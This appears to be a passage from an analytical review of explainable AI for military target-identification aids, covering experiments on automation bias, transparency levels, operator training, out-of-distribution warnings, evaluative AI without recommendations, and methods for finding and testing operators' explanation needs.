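Developers know far more about an aid than fits in a table, but including it all could make the table less useful to operators. Mueller and colleagues summarise an online experiment in which 600 people applied sets of written rules to short cases. The longer the rules, the slower and less accurate people were. One page like the table above would probably serve an operator best, with the full test report kept for the people who decide where the unit may use the aid.

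### The camouflaged soldier experiments

The closest experimental evidence comes from a series of studies at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. Around half the slides contained one soldier in some degree of camouflage. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second, and the students then said whether a soldier was there and how sure they were.

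In one experiment, an aid displayed its answer before the student responded. The experimenters told students that a computer routine scanned each picture for contrasts that suggested a human being. If the routine detected a probable person, the aid displayed the word "present" and a red circle. Otherwise, it displayed "absent" and a green circle. The students also knew how often their aid was right. This very short description covered the aid's method and reliability but not the kinds of mistake to expect.

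*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports an experiment in which 91 students saw 226 slides, some with no aid and others with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The probability that a student answered wrongly was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers call the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse, and found misuse more prevalent at every level of reliability.

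That finding is easy to misread, because the two probabilities apply to different numbers of slides. A very accurate aid gives students few chances to follow bad advice and many chances to reject good advice. If the two averages held for each aid, 100 slides would produce these errors:

| Aid's reliability | Errors when the aid was wrong | Errors when the aid was right | All errors by the student | Errors by the aid alone |
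|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers estimated error from the students' confidence ratings as well as their answers, and the averages may not have been the same for all three aids. On these figures, accepting every answer from the aid would have improved the results of students with the best aid and made the results of students with the worst aid much worse. Some of the gap between 0.27 and 0.13 may also come from the slides, if the ones the aid got wrong were hard for people too.

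Even so, the Fort Sill experiment casts some doubt on the view that a reliability figure is enough of a description. In the Canadian tests of a rifle-mounted identification device, disclosing its reliability led people to rely on it appropriately, but at Fort Sill the level of reliability apparently made no difference to the pattern of errors. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that this might have been because students received the figure early on, and that feedback after every slide might have worked better.

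Students behaved differently when they saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who had learned that the aid had performed far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the students justified their choice by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves. The same students might have relied too much on an aid that showed its answer first, so the order of events on the screen may matter as much as anything in the description.

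The group then tested whether it helps to tell people why the aid might err. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with the same kind of task. Students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained that the aid looks for human-like shapes and that the shading of a tree can resemble one. Students who knew this trusted the aid more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

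So students relied on the aids more, but not more appropriately. The extra reliance helped students with a good aid, who had been rejecting accurate advice after seeing a few errors, but it led students with a poor aid to follow bad advice. The sentence about trees was true of both aids but didn't include how often trees caused either one to make mistakes. Students seem to have taken it as an excuse for the errors they had seen.

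It is less clear that a fuller description would have the same effect. The aid reported "present" without marking a place, and if the slides disappeared as quickly as in the earlier experiments, students had no chance to check whether the "soldier" was a shadow. An analyst with a marked vehicle on the screen can zoom in on the rear deck to check. The table above also gives a rate of 20% for tankers, so the analyst has reason to be cautious where tankers are common and confident where there are none. None of these experiments tested a list of measured confusions on people who had time to use it, and supporters of the idea most need to test that version.

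An experiment outside the military suggests how operators might learn such patterns. In a study described by Mueller and colleagues, Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no experience of machine learning a program that sorted text messages by topic. Some participants saw which words had most influenced each decision and the probability the program assigned to its answer. They could also add words, remove them or change their weight, and see the effect. When participants later had to predict how the program would sort new messages, those who had seen the explanations understood it about 50% better. They also made fewer corrections to the program, but their corrections improved it more.

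Here people came to understand the whole system from the reasons for many single outputs. Analysts could do something similar in training by reviewing 50 of the aid's known mistakes with their heat maps and guessing its answer to the next picture. That would be a better use of heat maps than showing them to a sonar crew during a mine hunt. But a program that weighs individual words is much easier to learn than a neural network, and the people with technical backgrounds who studied heat maps of cats and horses remained poor at predicting failures.

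### Levels of transparency

Researchers on human-machine teams have their own scheme for what a system should reveal. The best known comes from Chen and colleagues (2014), who based it on the idea that a person is aware of a situation at three levels: noticing what is there, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A transparent aid supports each level in turn. For the vehicle on the road, it might show:

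- **Level 1, what the aid is doing:** "searching the valley road for launchers; one vehicle marked"
- **Level 2, why:** "cylinder on rear deck, four axles"
- **Level 3, what it expects and how uncertain it is:** "0.87; a picture from the side would probably rule out a tanker"

Mercado and colleagues tested the scheme in 2016 with an agent that helped people manage unmanned vehicles. According to the National Academies, adding the reasoning to the first level increased correct acceptance of the agent's advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased correct acceptance by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

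Chan's three displays resembled these levels, but correct rejection did not improve in her Australian ship-identification experiment. Her last display added projections, while Mercado's added uncertainty. It seems plausible that telling people what the aid is unsure about gives them grounds for overruling it, and that a forecast doesn't. This is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

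The three levels mostly concern the present case, so they leave out much of what a system description contains. The National Academies combined the scheme with several others into a longer list, which includes the system's capabilities and limitations, how it might err, whether it can handle the current situation, and environmental conditions that could affect it. The list also includes which raw data the system takes into account, so that people can recognise its limits and biases. The committee cites a review of 15 studies that found significant benefits from transparency. But the committee also found that the information shown in such studies varied widely, and that researchers still needed to establish which kinds were worth showing. The overall benefit is therefore weak support for a system description in particular.

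### What armed forces have undertaken to teach

Governments have already accepted part of this view. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that other states can endorse. Under Provision G, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it in a given context. The training is also meant to reduce automation bias. Under Provision F, the relevant defence personnel should be able to examine the system's data sources, design procedures and documentation.

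Provision G covers the approving commander as well as the operator, which makes sense for a system description. A commander who never sees the picture can't check a cylinder in it, but can decide that nobody will use the aid over snow. The provision doesn't say how much understanding is enough, so a state could claim to comply by giving an hour-long slide presentation. In a stricter test, analysts would have to look at pictures from several places and predict where the aid will go wrong before seeing its answers.

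### When people should learn it

Critics doubt that operators will remember such training when they need it. An analyst who learned in March that the aid confuses tankers with launchers may have 20 seconds in October to deal with a marked vehicle while two people talk on the radio. On the *Vincennes*, officers under pressure failed to use an altitude reading on the display in front of them, so operators under similar pressure seem unlikely to recall a table from a course.

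The National Academies report that researchers disagree about when people should learn about an AI system. Some, including Miller, think that people in demanding military situations have too little attention to spare for reviewing the system's performance, so they should learn about it beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. Others, including Endsley, think that what people learned beforehand will increasingly be out of date, because systems that learn can change their abilities and behaviour. They therefore want more transparency during the task.

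Updates can mislead an experienced operator even when they improve the aid. In the test described above, the aid wrongly marked 160 of the 8,000 vehicles that weren't launchers: 100 of the 500 fuel tankers and 60 of the 7,500 others. Suppose a new version marks only 25 of the tankers but also marks 50 of 500 buses and 35 of the remaining 7,000 vehicles. Wrong marks fall from 160 to 110, but an analyst who learned the old version will inspect marked tankers carefully and accept marked buses without a close look.

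An armed force can limit this problem by freezing the aid's version during an operation and repeating the same tests before each release. The briefing then needs to cover only the changes, such as fewer errors on tankers and new errors on buses. This won't work for a system that keeps learning in the field. Even when the software is frozen, the description can go out of date as conditions change, for example if the enemy starts to hide launchers under bus bodies.

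Another objection, which is correct, is that the description doesn't tell the analyst whether a particular vehicle is one of the mistakes. In the valley with the depot, the analyst still has 55 marked vehicles, of which about nine are launchers. If the picture is too poor to show hoses, the analyst can ask for another picture or reject the identification, but can't tell which of the vehicles are launchers.

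### Warnings about unfamiliar pictures

Operators can't remember everything in the description, so designers can show each item only when it applies. The simplest version needs no additional AI. The drone already records the time and its camera angle, and weather reports show where there is snow. A short program compares these with the tested conditions and, when they don't match, displays a warning such as "not tested over snow" beside the score.

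A second method analyzes the picture itself. As with the similar examples in the previous section, it uses the list of numbers that the network produces just before its final layer.

1. The computer stores these lists for the training pictures.
2. For each new picture, it measures the distance to the nearest stored lists.
3. Developers run familiar pictures that the network hasn't trained on, and set a limit that 95% of them fall within.
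4. During a mission, any picture beyond the limit gets a warning or loses its score.

With that limit, the aid will still give about 50 needless warnings for every 1,000 vehicles in ordinary desert. Dzindolet and colleagues describe research by Bliss and others on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people come to ignore an alarm that has been wrong before. The effect was weaker when people were told how trustworthy the alarm was. The aid could also count its warnings. If 700 of the last 1,000 pictures are beyond the limit instead of about 50, the conditions have almost certainly changed, and one message to the whole crew would be more useful than 700 separate warnings.

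There is some evidence that pointing out unusual features helps people correct a model's errors. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Mueller and colleagues summarise, 1,250 people used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. Some apartments had odd features, such as far too many rooms, and the model got their prices wrong. Showing people more of the data behind the model made them worse at noticing the odd feature and correcting the price, while drawing their attention to the feature helped. Pricing apartments is very different from identifying targets, but designers of targeting systems face a similar choice between giving a full explanation on every case and a short warning on a few.

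Such a warning will never appear for an ordinary fuel tanker, which looks like the tankers in the training data but which the aid still confuses with launchers. To allow for this confusion, the analyst has to know the aid's measured errors. Otherwise the display has to repeat them on every marked vehicle, and people would eventually stop reading them.

The method can also miss objects that are new. It measures distance only in the features that the network has learned, so a farm trailer with a water tank may land among the launchers and get a high score without a warning. The National Academies say that researchers need to pay particular attention to situations like this, in which a system is near the limits of its abilities and can't detect this. Until researchers solve the problem, people have to provide the warning. For example, an intelligence officer who hears that farmers in the valley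 have started towing water on four-axle trailers can tell the analysts that morning.

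## The view that explanations are the wrong remedy

Some critics think armed forces expect too much of explanations, but they disagree about what to do instead. One wants people to train with a particular system until they can predict it. Others would keep only the explanations that let an operator check the answer, and another proposes an aid that gives no answer.

### Which systems have to be explainable

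The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both name explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues against making it a general requirement. He first sets aside three groups of systems:

- Weapons that contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, flies towards anything that emits the right kind of radar signal.
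- Systems whose AI is so simple that people can already follow how it works.
- Systems with opaque AI in jobs where targeting mistakes are unlikely. His example is a program that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight.

The launcher detector fits none of these descriptions. It uses a neural network and mistakes tankers for launchers. Wood writes mainly about weapons that select and attack targets, and doesn't discuss decision-support aids as a class. His closest category is "in the loop", in which a person controls at least some of the targeting decisions. He doesn't exempt those systems, and he doubts that explanations will help the people who use them.

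One reason is that a short explanation may leave out whatever caused the mistake, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist to understand it. Wood also repeats an example from Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one explains the answer "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". His other worry is false security, since commanders may assume that anyone can operate a system that explains itself, and officials may treat explainability as a formality to complete before they approve it.

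The worry about length is consistent with the experiments on pilots and ship identification, where explanations often took extra time. The worry about false security is a prediction, and Wood gives no case in which a force cut its training because a system provided explanations. His main historical example is the *Vincennes*. He quotes an account that blames the crew's overconfidence in the system. That account fits the record poorly, because the crew disregarded the system's altitude reading, which showed that the aircraft was climbing and needed no explanation. His own conclusion, that the people and the machine worked badly together, is sounder.

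Wood accepts much of the case for explanations. He thinks engineers should have them wherever possible, because they speed up design and repair. If the aid marks every tanker in a depot as a launcher, engineers need to know whether it responds to the cylinders or to the sand. Investigators of a mistaken strike also need explanations to work out whether the fault lay with the aid, its data or the operator. This is easier if the aid stored its evidence at the time, since an update may have changed the network before they begin.

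### Whether people meet the same standard

Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, points out that people can't give reliable accounts of their own decisions either. She cites an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide as a laundry detergent, but they explained the choice by saying, for example, that they liked the box. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women in photographs, and the researcher sometimes gave them the photograph of the woman they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 25% of the time, and when they didn't, they had no trouble explaining why they preferred the woman in the photograph.

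A sceptic could build an argument on this:

1. Commanders act on the judgement of human analysts.
2. Analysts can't reliably say what produced their judgement.
3. Commanders should hold an aid to the same standard as an analyst.
4. So they have no good reason to demand a true account from the aid.

Kovite, a lawyer with the American Red Cross and the US Army Reserve, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She wants explainable AI because she thinks it could become easier to correct than people are. One of her examples is the US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The intended target was a similar building nearby. A member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing the attack from the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. That answer repeated the assumption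 the airman had questioned. An aircrew in that position needs evidence, whether the identification comes from a person or a machine.

The second premise is also weaker for target identification than for detergent. Kovite notes that people can often say what influenced them when it was noticeable and could plausibly have had that effect. Hoses on the back of a vehicle meet both conditions. A second analyst can also look for the hoses, whatever influenced the first analyst. As for the third premise, there is some reason to be stricter with an aid, because every unit that uses it may make the same mistake on the same day.

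Kovite's comparison does count against some machine explanations. She describes conscious reasoning as a press secretary for decisions the mind has already made. A language model that writes text to fit a classifier's label plays much the same role. If developers produce explanations this way, the machine will have the human weakness she hopes it will avoid.

### Explanations that let the operator check the answer

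*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the most precise sceptical argument. Fok and Weld's goal is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They claim that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the AI's answer is correct.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way out, and without an explanation the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and quickly see that the answer is right. But if the drawn path goes through a wall, there may still be another way out. If the person instead wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough, and Fok and Weld expect that the AI would have to draw the shortest path to each of the three.

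They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| | Number of results | Person and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than either alone even when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. But Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes came from mazes and question-answering tasks. The theory does fit the mine-hunting trial, in which heat maps slowed sonar operators without making them more accurate.

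An analyst can sometimes verify the aid's identification by looking at the image. If the aid points to a missile on a raised launch rail, the analyst can look and see it. "Cylinder on rear deck" is just as easy to confirm but doesn't verify the identification, because a tanker has a cylinder too. Fok and Weld call this kind of mistake plausible but wrong. The answer can also be right when the explanation is wrong. The shading may fall on the sand beside a real launcher, and an analyst who rejects the identification for that reason is mistaken.

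Other checks work in only one direction, as in the maze. Visible hoses are strong evidence against a launcher, but not seeing hoses doesn't rule out a tanker, because they may be out of sight. A good decoy can defeat the check altogether, because someone built it to look real.

Claims about a person's affiliation are much harder to verify. Suppose an aid searches phone records and reports that a phone's user belongs to an armed group, citing eleven calls to known members and two changes of SIM card. The analyst can confirm both facts, but they could also be true of a member's brother or landlord. Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 phones in the district belong to members, and that the pattern fits half of the members and 0.5% of everyone else. The aid picks out 100 members and about 500 other people, and gives the same kind of true reasons for all of them. The analyst has no image to inspect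 that would settle who is a member, and may never find out. Fok and Weld make a related point about predicting human behaviour, which depends partly on factors that neither the person nor the AI can observe.

Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that a partial check may still be worth having. Fok and Weld themselves think that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze could save enough work to be useful. Officers could check items on the navy's evidence lists against their instruments, even if this didn't settle what the aircraft was. In the phone example, the reasons can't confirm that someone is a member, but they can help an analyst reject the claim. An analyst who knows that the two "known members" are the user's cousins has an innocent explanation for the calls, which they would not have thought of from a bare score of 0.87.

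Fok and Weld also think that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone is making a single decision. A note that directs the analyst to a missile on the rail is useful even if the network responded to something else. This seems right when the analyst can settle the matter by looking, but it is less convincing when the analyst has to combine the picture with the score, because they might count the same evidence twice.

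Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the aid turned out to be right. Suppose an operator who is right 60% of the time accepts advice from an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. If the aid is wrong in this case, the usual definition counts the decision as overreliance. Fok and Weld would call it appropriate, because the operator followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. By their standard, an experiment that only counts how often people accepted wrong advice can count sensible decisions as overreliance.

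Their argument covers only decisions about individual cases. They accept that explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model, auditing it or learning something new from it.

### Testing, restricted use and training

Other sceptics would put the effort into testing the aid before the mission. They argue that its mistakes are regular enough for tests to find many of them, and that a commander can act on the results without requiring anything more from an operator who has 20 seconds.

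Limiting where the aid may be used can make its marks much more reliable. In the valley with the fuel depot, the aid marked 9 launchers, 40 tankers and about 6 other vehicles, so 16% of its marks were right. Suppose that 180 of the 200 tankers park inside the depot and none of the launchers do. If the commander forbids use of the aid inside the fence, 36 of the wrong marks disappear. That leaves 9 launchers, 4 tankers and 6 other vehicles, so 47% of the marks are right, with no change to the display. However, an enemy who learns of the rule can hide a launcher in the depot.

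Wood cares most about training. He compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. Nobody can read the dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and he doubts that a stranger could learn to do so from a written description. He therefore wants each system to have dedicated handlers who work with it from its training through to its use in the field.

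The comparison with a dog is helpful, but it makes the aid seem easier to judge than it is. A dog's handler usually finds out soon whether the dog was right, and can see when it is excited or confused. An analyst often gets no such feedback, and each update to the aid makes some of the analyst's experience out of date. A unit could reduce both problems by practising after each update on pictures with known answers.

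Explanations can also improve testing. A heat map that shades the background, as in the demonstration with wolves and huskies, gives developers a reason to test the aid in other surroundings, which an overall accuracy figure does not. Tests also have limits, and Wood himself says that no training can include every situation from every angle and in all weathers. When a new kind of vehicle appears, there may be no rule for it, and the operator has to judge it on the evidence.

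### An aid that recommends nothing

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the trouble starts with the recommendation. Once the screen shows "launcher", the operator has to judge the aid as well as the vehicle, and the usual explanation gives reasons only for the aid's answer. According to research by Klein and colleagues that Miller cites, experts instead use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then look for evidence about each. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller also cites, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

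Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI". The aid may rule out unlikely possibilities, but it doesn't have to choose among the rest. The operator picks a hypothesis, and the aid shows the evidence for and against it, regardless of how likely the aid rates it. In his example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses. The display highlights three, and the doctor can explore each one.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, give a way to calculate the evidence:

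weight of a feature for a hypothesis = ln(how common the feature is if the hypothesis is true / how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the feature makes no difference.

Suppose that the vehicle on the country road could be a launcher, a fuel tanker or a decoy, and that all three are equally likely at first. A long cylinder is visible on 90% of each. No hoses are visible on 90% of launchers and decoys, but on only 30% of tankers. No tyre tracks lead to 80% of decoys, which crews often lower into place, or to 20% of launchers and tankers. (All these figures are invented.) The aid could then show:

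| Evidence in the picture | Launcher | Fuel tanker | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cylinder on the rear deck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No hoses visible | +0.4 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| No tyre tracks | −0.9 | −0.9 | +1.4 |

For the launcher, the weight of the missing hoses is the logarithm of the ratio 0.90/0.60, where 0.60 is the average for the other two. The cylinder has no weight because it is equally common on all three.

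From the same figures, the aid could calculate a probability of 75% for a decoy, 19% for a launcher and 6% for a tanker, and recommend "decoy". In Miller's design, the analyst weighs the evidence instead. Le and colleagues also let the person reduce the weight of a feature that doesn't matter in a particular case. An analyst who knows that heavy rain fell overnight would ignore the missing tracks, since rain could have washed them away. The launcher and the decoy would then be equally likely, at 43% each, and the analyst should ask for another picture.

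This demands more of the analyst than a recommendation does:

| | Recommendation | Evidence for each hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "Launcher, 0.87" | Three possibilities, to which the analyst may add another |
| What the analyst reads | A label and a score, perhaps with reasons | Up to nine weights |
| What the analyst decides | Whether to accept the label | Which possibility fits best, and whether it fits well enough to report |
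| Likely mistake | Accepting a plausible wrong answer | Weighing the evidence badly, or never considering the right answer |

The design also needs information that many aids lack. The launcher detector described earlier was trained without decoys, so it would have nothing to put in that column. Someone also has to extract features such as hoses and tracks from the picture, whereas Le and colleagues used property sales data that already listed six facts about each house. And when an analyst is searching a large area, the aid still has to draw attention to some vehicles, and drawing a box around one already suggests that it is a target.

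Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore the options. He expects it to take more mental effort, and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The approach would probably work better for preparing target files than for air defence.

### Tests of evidence without a recommendation

The early experiments have produced conflicting results. Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation with the evidence for it. The first group followed fewer wrong predictions but also rejected slightly more correct ones.

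Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that someone earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about that person. Their estimates were graded by Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.230 for participants who could call up evidence for and against, 0.200 for those with no help, and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences could have been due to chance. Of the 91 people who could open the evidence, only 57 did so in every round, which supports Miller's worry that people may ignore it.

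Two later experiments add evidence on time pressure and on how readily people say yes. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants worked without AI, with a display that organised the patient's information, or with the same kind of display followed by a recommendation. One in four recommendations was wrong.

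With the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. With the organised information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could have been due to chance, and so could the difference between the two displays. None of the displays slowed people down. The information-only display didn't set out evidence for and against each choice, so this was not a full test of Miller's design. The result is still a reason not to assume that experts under pressure do best without a recommendation.

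The timing may have mattered, because the recommendation appeared only at the end, when many participants had already chosen an answer and could use it to check their judgement. Some said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think. However, answers that people settled on before it appeared were also more accurate in that condition (64%, against 55% with the information alone), so the recommendation probably accounts for only part of the gain. Showing the aid's answer last is also risky, because people may stick to their own answer even when the aid is better, as most of the students at Fort Sill did.

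Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured the response criterion directly. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no help. Others used a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Some of these saw its recommendation, with or without further material, and the rest saw only evidence to explore.

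Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but their criterion, or threshold for saying yes, did. People who saw a bare recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no help, so they said yes more readily. The difference was 0.34 for people who saw a recommendation with reasons and uncertainty cues. For people who saw only the evidence, the difference was 0.09, which could have been chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

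Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and in target identification it could mean that analysts accept more tankers as launchers. But their participants started out very reluctant to say yes, with a criterion of about 1.2 in their model. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and both kinds of case equally common, the best criterion is 0, so the recommendations may have moved people in the right direction. The gap between the bare recommendation and the evidence alone is only 0.10, which is small when each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

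The increase in time was clearer. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. If the same difference applied to the 55 vehicles that the aid marked in the valley with the depot, the analyst would need about 18 more minutes with the evidence alone.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes that the aid rank the hypotheses by the arguments for and against each, and let the user reweight arguments or add new ones. An analyst could then start with the most likely hypothesis and might save some of those minutes. But a list with "launcher" at the top is close to a recommendation, and the analyst may accept it as readily as one.

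## How operators' needs are found and tested

The four views disagree partly over what "need" means. It can mean what operators ask for, what they use once it's on the screen, or what improves their decisions. These can differ. Air-defence officers asked for a rationale, while half of the operators in the mine-hunting trial liked heat maps that didn't make them more accurate. Each meaning also requires its own research method.

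### Asking operators what they want to know

A request such as "the aid must be explainable" is too vague to build from or test. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cites a definition by Köhl and colleagues that requires stating who needs the explanation, in what context, and about which aspect of the system. The requirement "An image analyst with 20 seconds must be able to see which part of the picture led to the label" includes all three, and a designer can test whether a display meets it. But there is no standard practice for finding such requirements.

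Interviewers often start from a list of questions that users might ask. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the best-known list, the XAI Question Bank, which has more than 50 questions in nine categories. For the vehicle marked 0.87, they might become:

| Category | An analyst's question | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
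| Why | Why is this a launcher? | Reasons for the detection |
| Why not | Why isn't it a fuel tanker? | Reasons |
| What if | What would the aid answer if a net covered the cylinder? | Reasons |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the answer to be "tanker"? | Reasons |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the answer? | Reasons |
| How | How does the aid generally recognise launchers? | System description |
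| Performance | How often is it right in country like this? | System description |
| Data | Did it train on pictures with snow? | System description |
| Output | What does 0.87 mean, and what am I supposed to do with it? | System description |

An interviewer who asks only "why" questions will conclude that operators want reasons, so a question bank like this one helps keep the interview fair to the other views. However, the bank didn't come directly from users. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers at IBM, who said what they thought users of their products would ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports several needs that were missing from the bank but came up repeatedly when researchers watched people work with an AI system.

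Operators may also find it hard to say what they would want from an aid they have never used. Cognitive task analysis avoids this problem by asking about their work. The interviewer takes an expert through a real case, such as a tanker they nearly reported as a launcher, and asks what they noticed first, what they expected to see next, and what changed their mind. If noticing hoses changed their mind, a display should make hoses easy to find, even if the expert would never have thought to ask for that. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe an analysis of this general kind in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*. It started from the decision problems of US Navy tactical officers and led to the prototype with the Basis for Assessment display.

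### A planner and a junior analyst

A US defence project on cyber security shows how researchers get from interviews to a design. Its intended user was the planner of a cyber protection team, a unit that defends military computer networks. The planner works out which systems matter to a mission, who might attack them and what the team should do, then briefs superiors.

1. The researchers read documents, observed the work and interviewed more than 20 people. They kept hearing that the military had huge stores of data on past incidents that nobody had time to analyse.
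2. An instructor at the US Army's intelligence school described how junior analysts prepare findings that a senior analyst then has to defend to a commander. The researchers adopted this as their model, with the AI as the junior analyst and the planner as the senior one.
3. They used the three levels of transparency described earlier to list what the AI would take in, infer and predict, and what the planner might question at each level. For example, the planner might ask why the AI had treated another network as similar to the one under threat. They listed sources of uncertainty separately, including the possibility that an attacker had hidden its activity.
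4. They drew sample screens and discussed them with 10 experts in three sessions.

The experts liked the concept but consistently asked to be able to correct the information the AI used. Network maps were often out of date. Some recorded incidents were harmless, such as one that happened every time a system started up, and the experts wanted to filter these out. This need is easy to overlook in a debate about what the aid should tell the operator. An image analyst who learns that farmers now tow water tanks on four-axle trailers might want to enter that once, instead of remembering it for every marked vehicle.

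The study is good evidence that planners need to see assumptions and sources, since they have to justify their conclusions to other people. It is weaker evidence about what an operator with 20 seconds needs, because some of these planners prepare missions a year or more ahead. The experts also saw drawings rather than a working AI, so they couldn't find out whether they would use everything they had asked for. The researchers intended to test the explanations later in a simulation.

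### Watching what operators use

A working prototype can record which panels people open, in what order and for how long. If analysts open the heat map for 3 vehicles in 100, designers have reason to doubt a survey in which the same analysts called it essential. But how often people open a panel is a poor measure of its value. An analyst might open the note about snow once a year and avoid a serious mistake that day, or open the heat map constantly because it's confusing.

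Eye tracking has a similar limit. Vachon and Tremblay, in *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making*, tracked people's eye movements in a simulation where they judged risk from a radar display. Across almost 10,000 classifications, the eye data explained 77.9% of the variation in how long a decision took, but could not predict whether the decision was right. The eye data did better at explaining differences between people, accounting for 45.9% of the variation in accuracy. So eye tracking might help identify operators who are struggling, but it can't replace counting their mistakes.

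Which information people open also matters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. A log that counted both as "used the explanation panel" would hide this difference.

### Comparing decisions with and without an explanation

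To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare results with and without it, either between groups or for the same people on different cases. Vasu, Hu and colleagues made this comparison in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, using an image search that learned from the user's feedback. They collected 476 sessions from online workers, each of whom searched for two kinds of everyday object, once with heat maps showing what the system had matched and once without.

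Heat maps might help people search for objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes. For these objects, people found an average of 18.9 pictures with the maps and 17.7 without. The difference (*p* = 0.09) met the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but not the more usual 0.05. For objects in uncluttered scenes, the maps gave no benefit and may have done harm. The researchers also chose the kinds of object partly because a pilot study suggested that heat maps would help with them, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in an arbitrary search.

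Mueller and colleagues urge AI researchers to report the participants, instructions, procedures and control conditions of such experiments as fully as psychologists do. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, about research funded by Australia's defence department, reports that people allocated resources better, and trusted an AI planner more, when they were given explanations. But it does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so a navy could not judge from it whether the gain would justify the cost.

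### What to measure

Trust questionnaires are easy to run and popular, but they measure an attitude, and an operator who trusts an aid may still check every answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' reports of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

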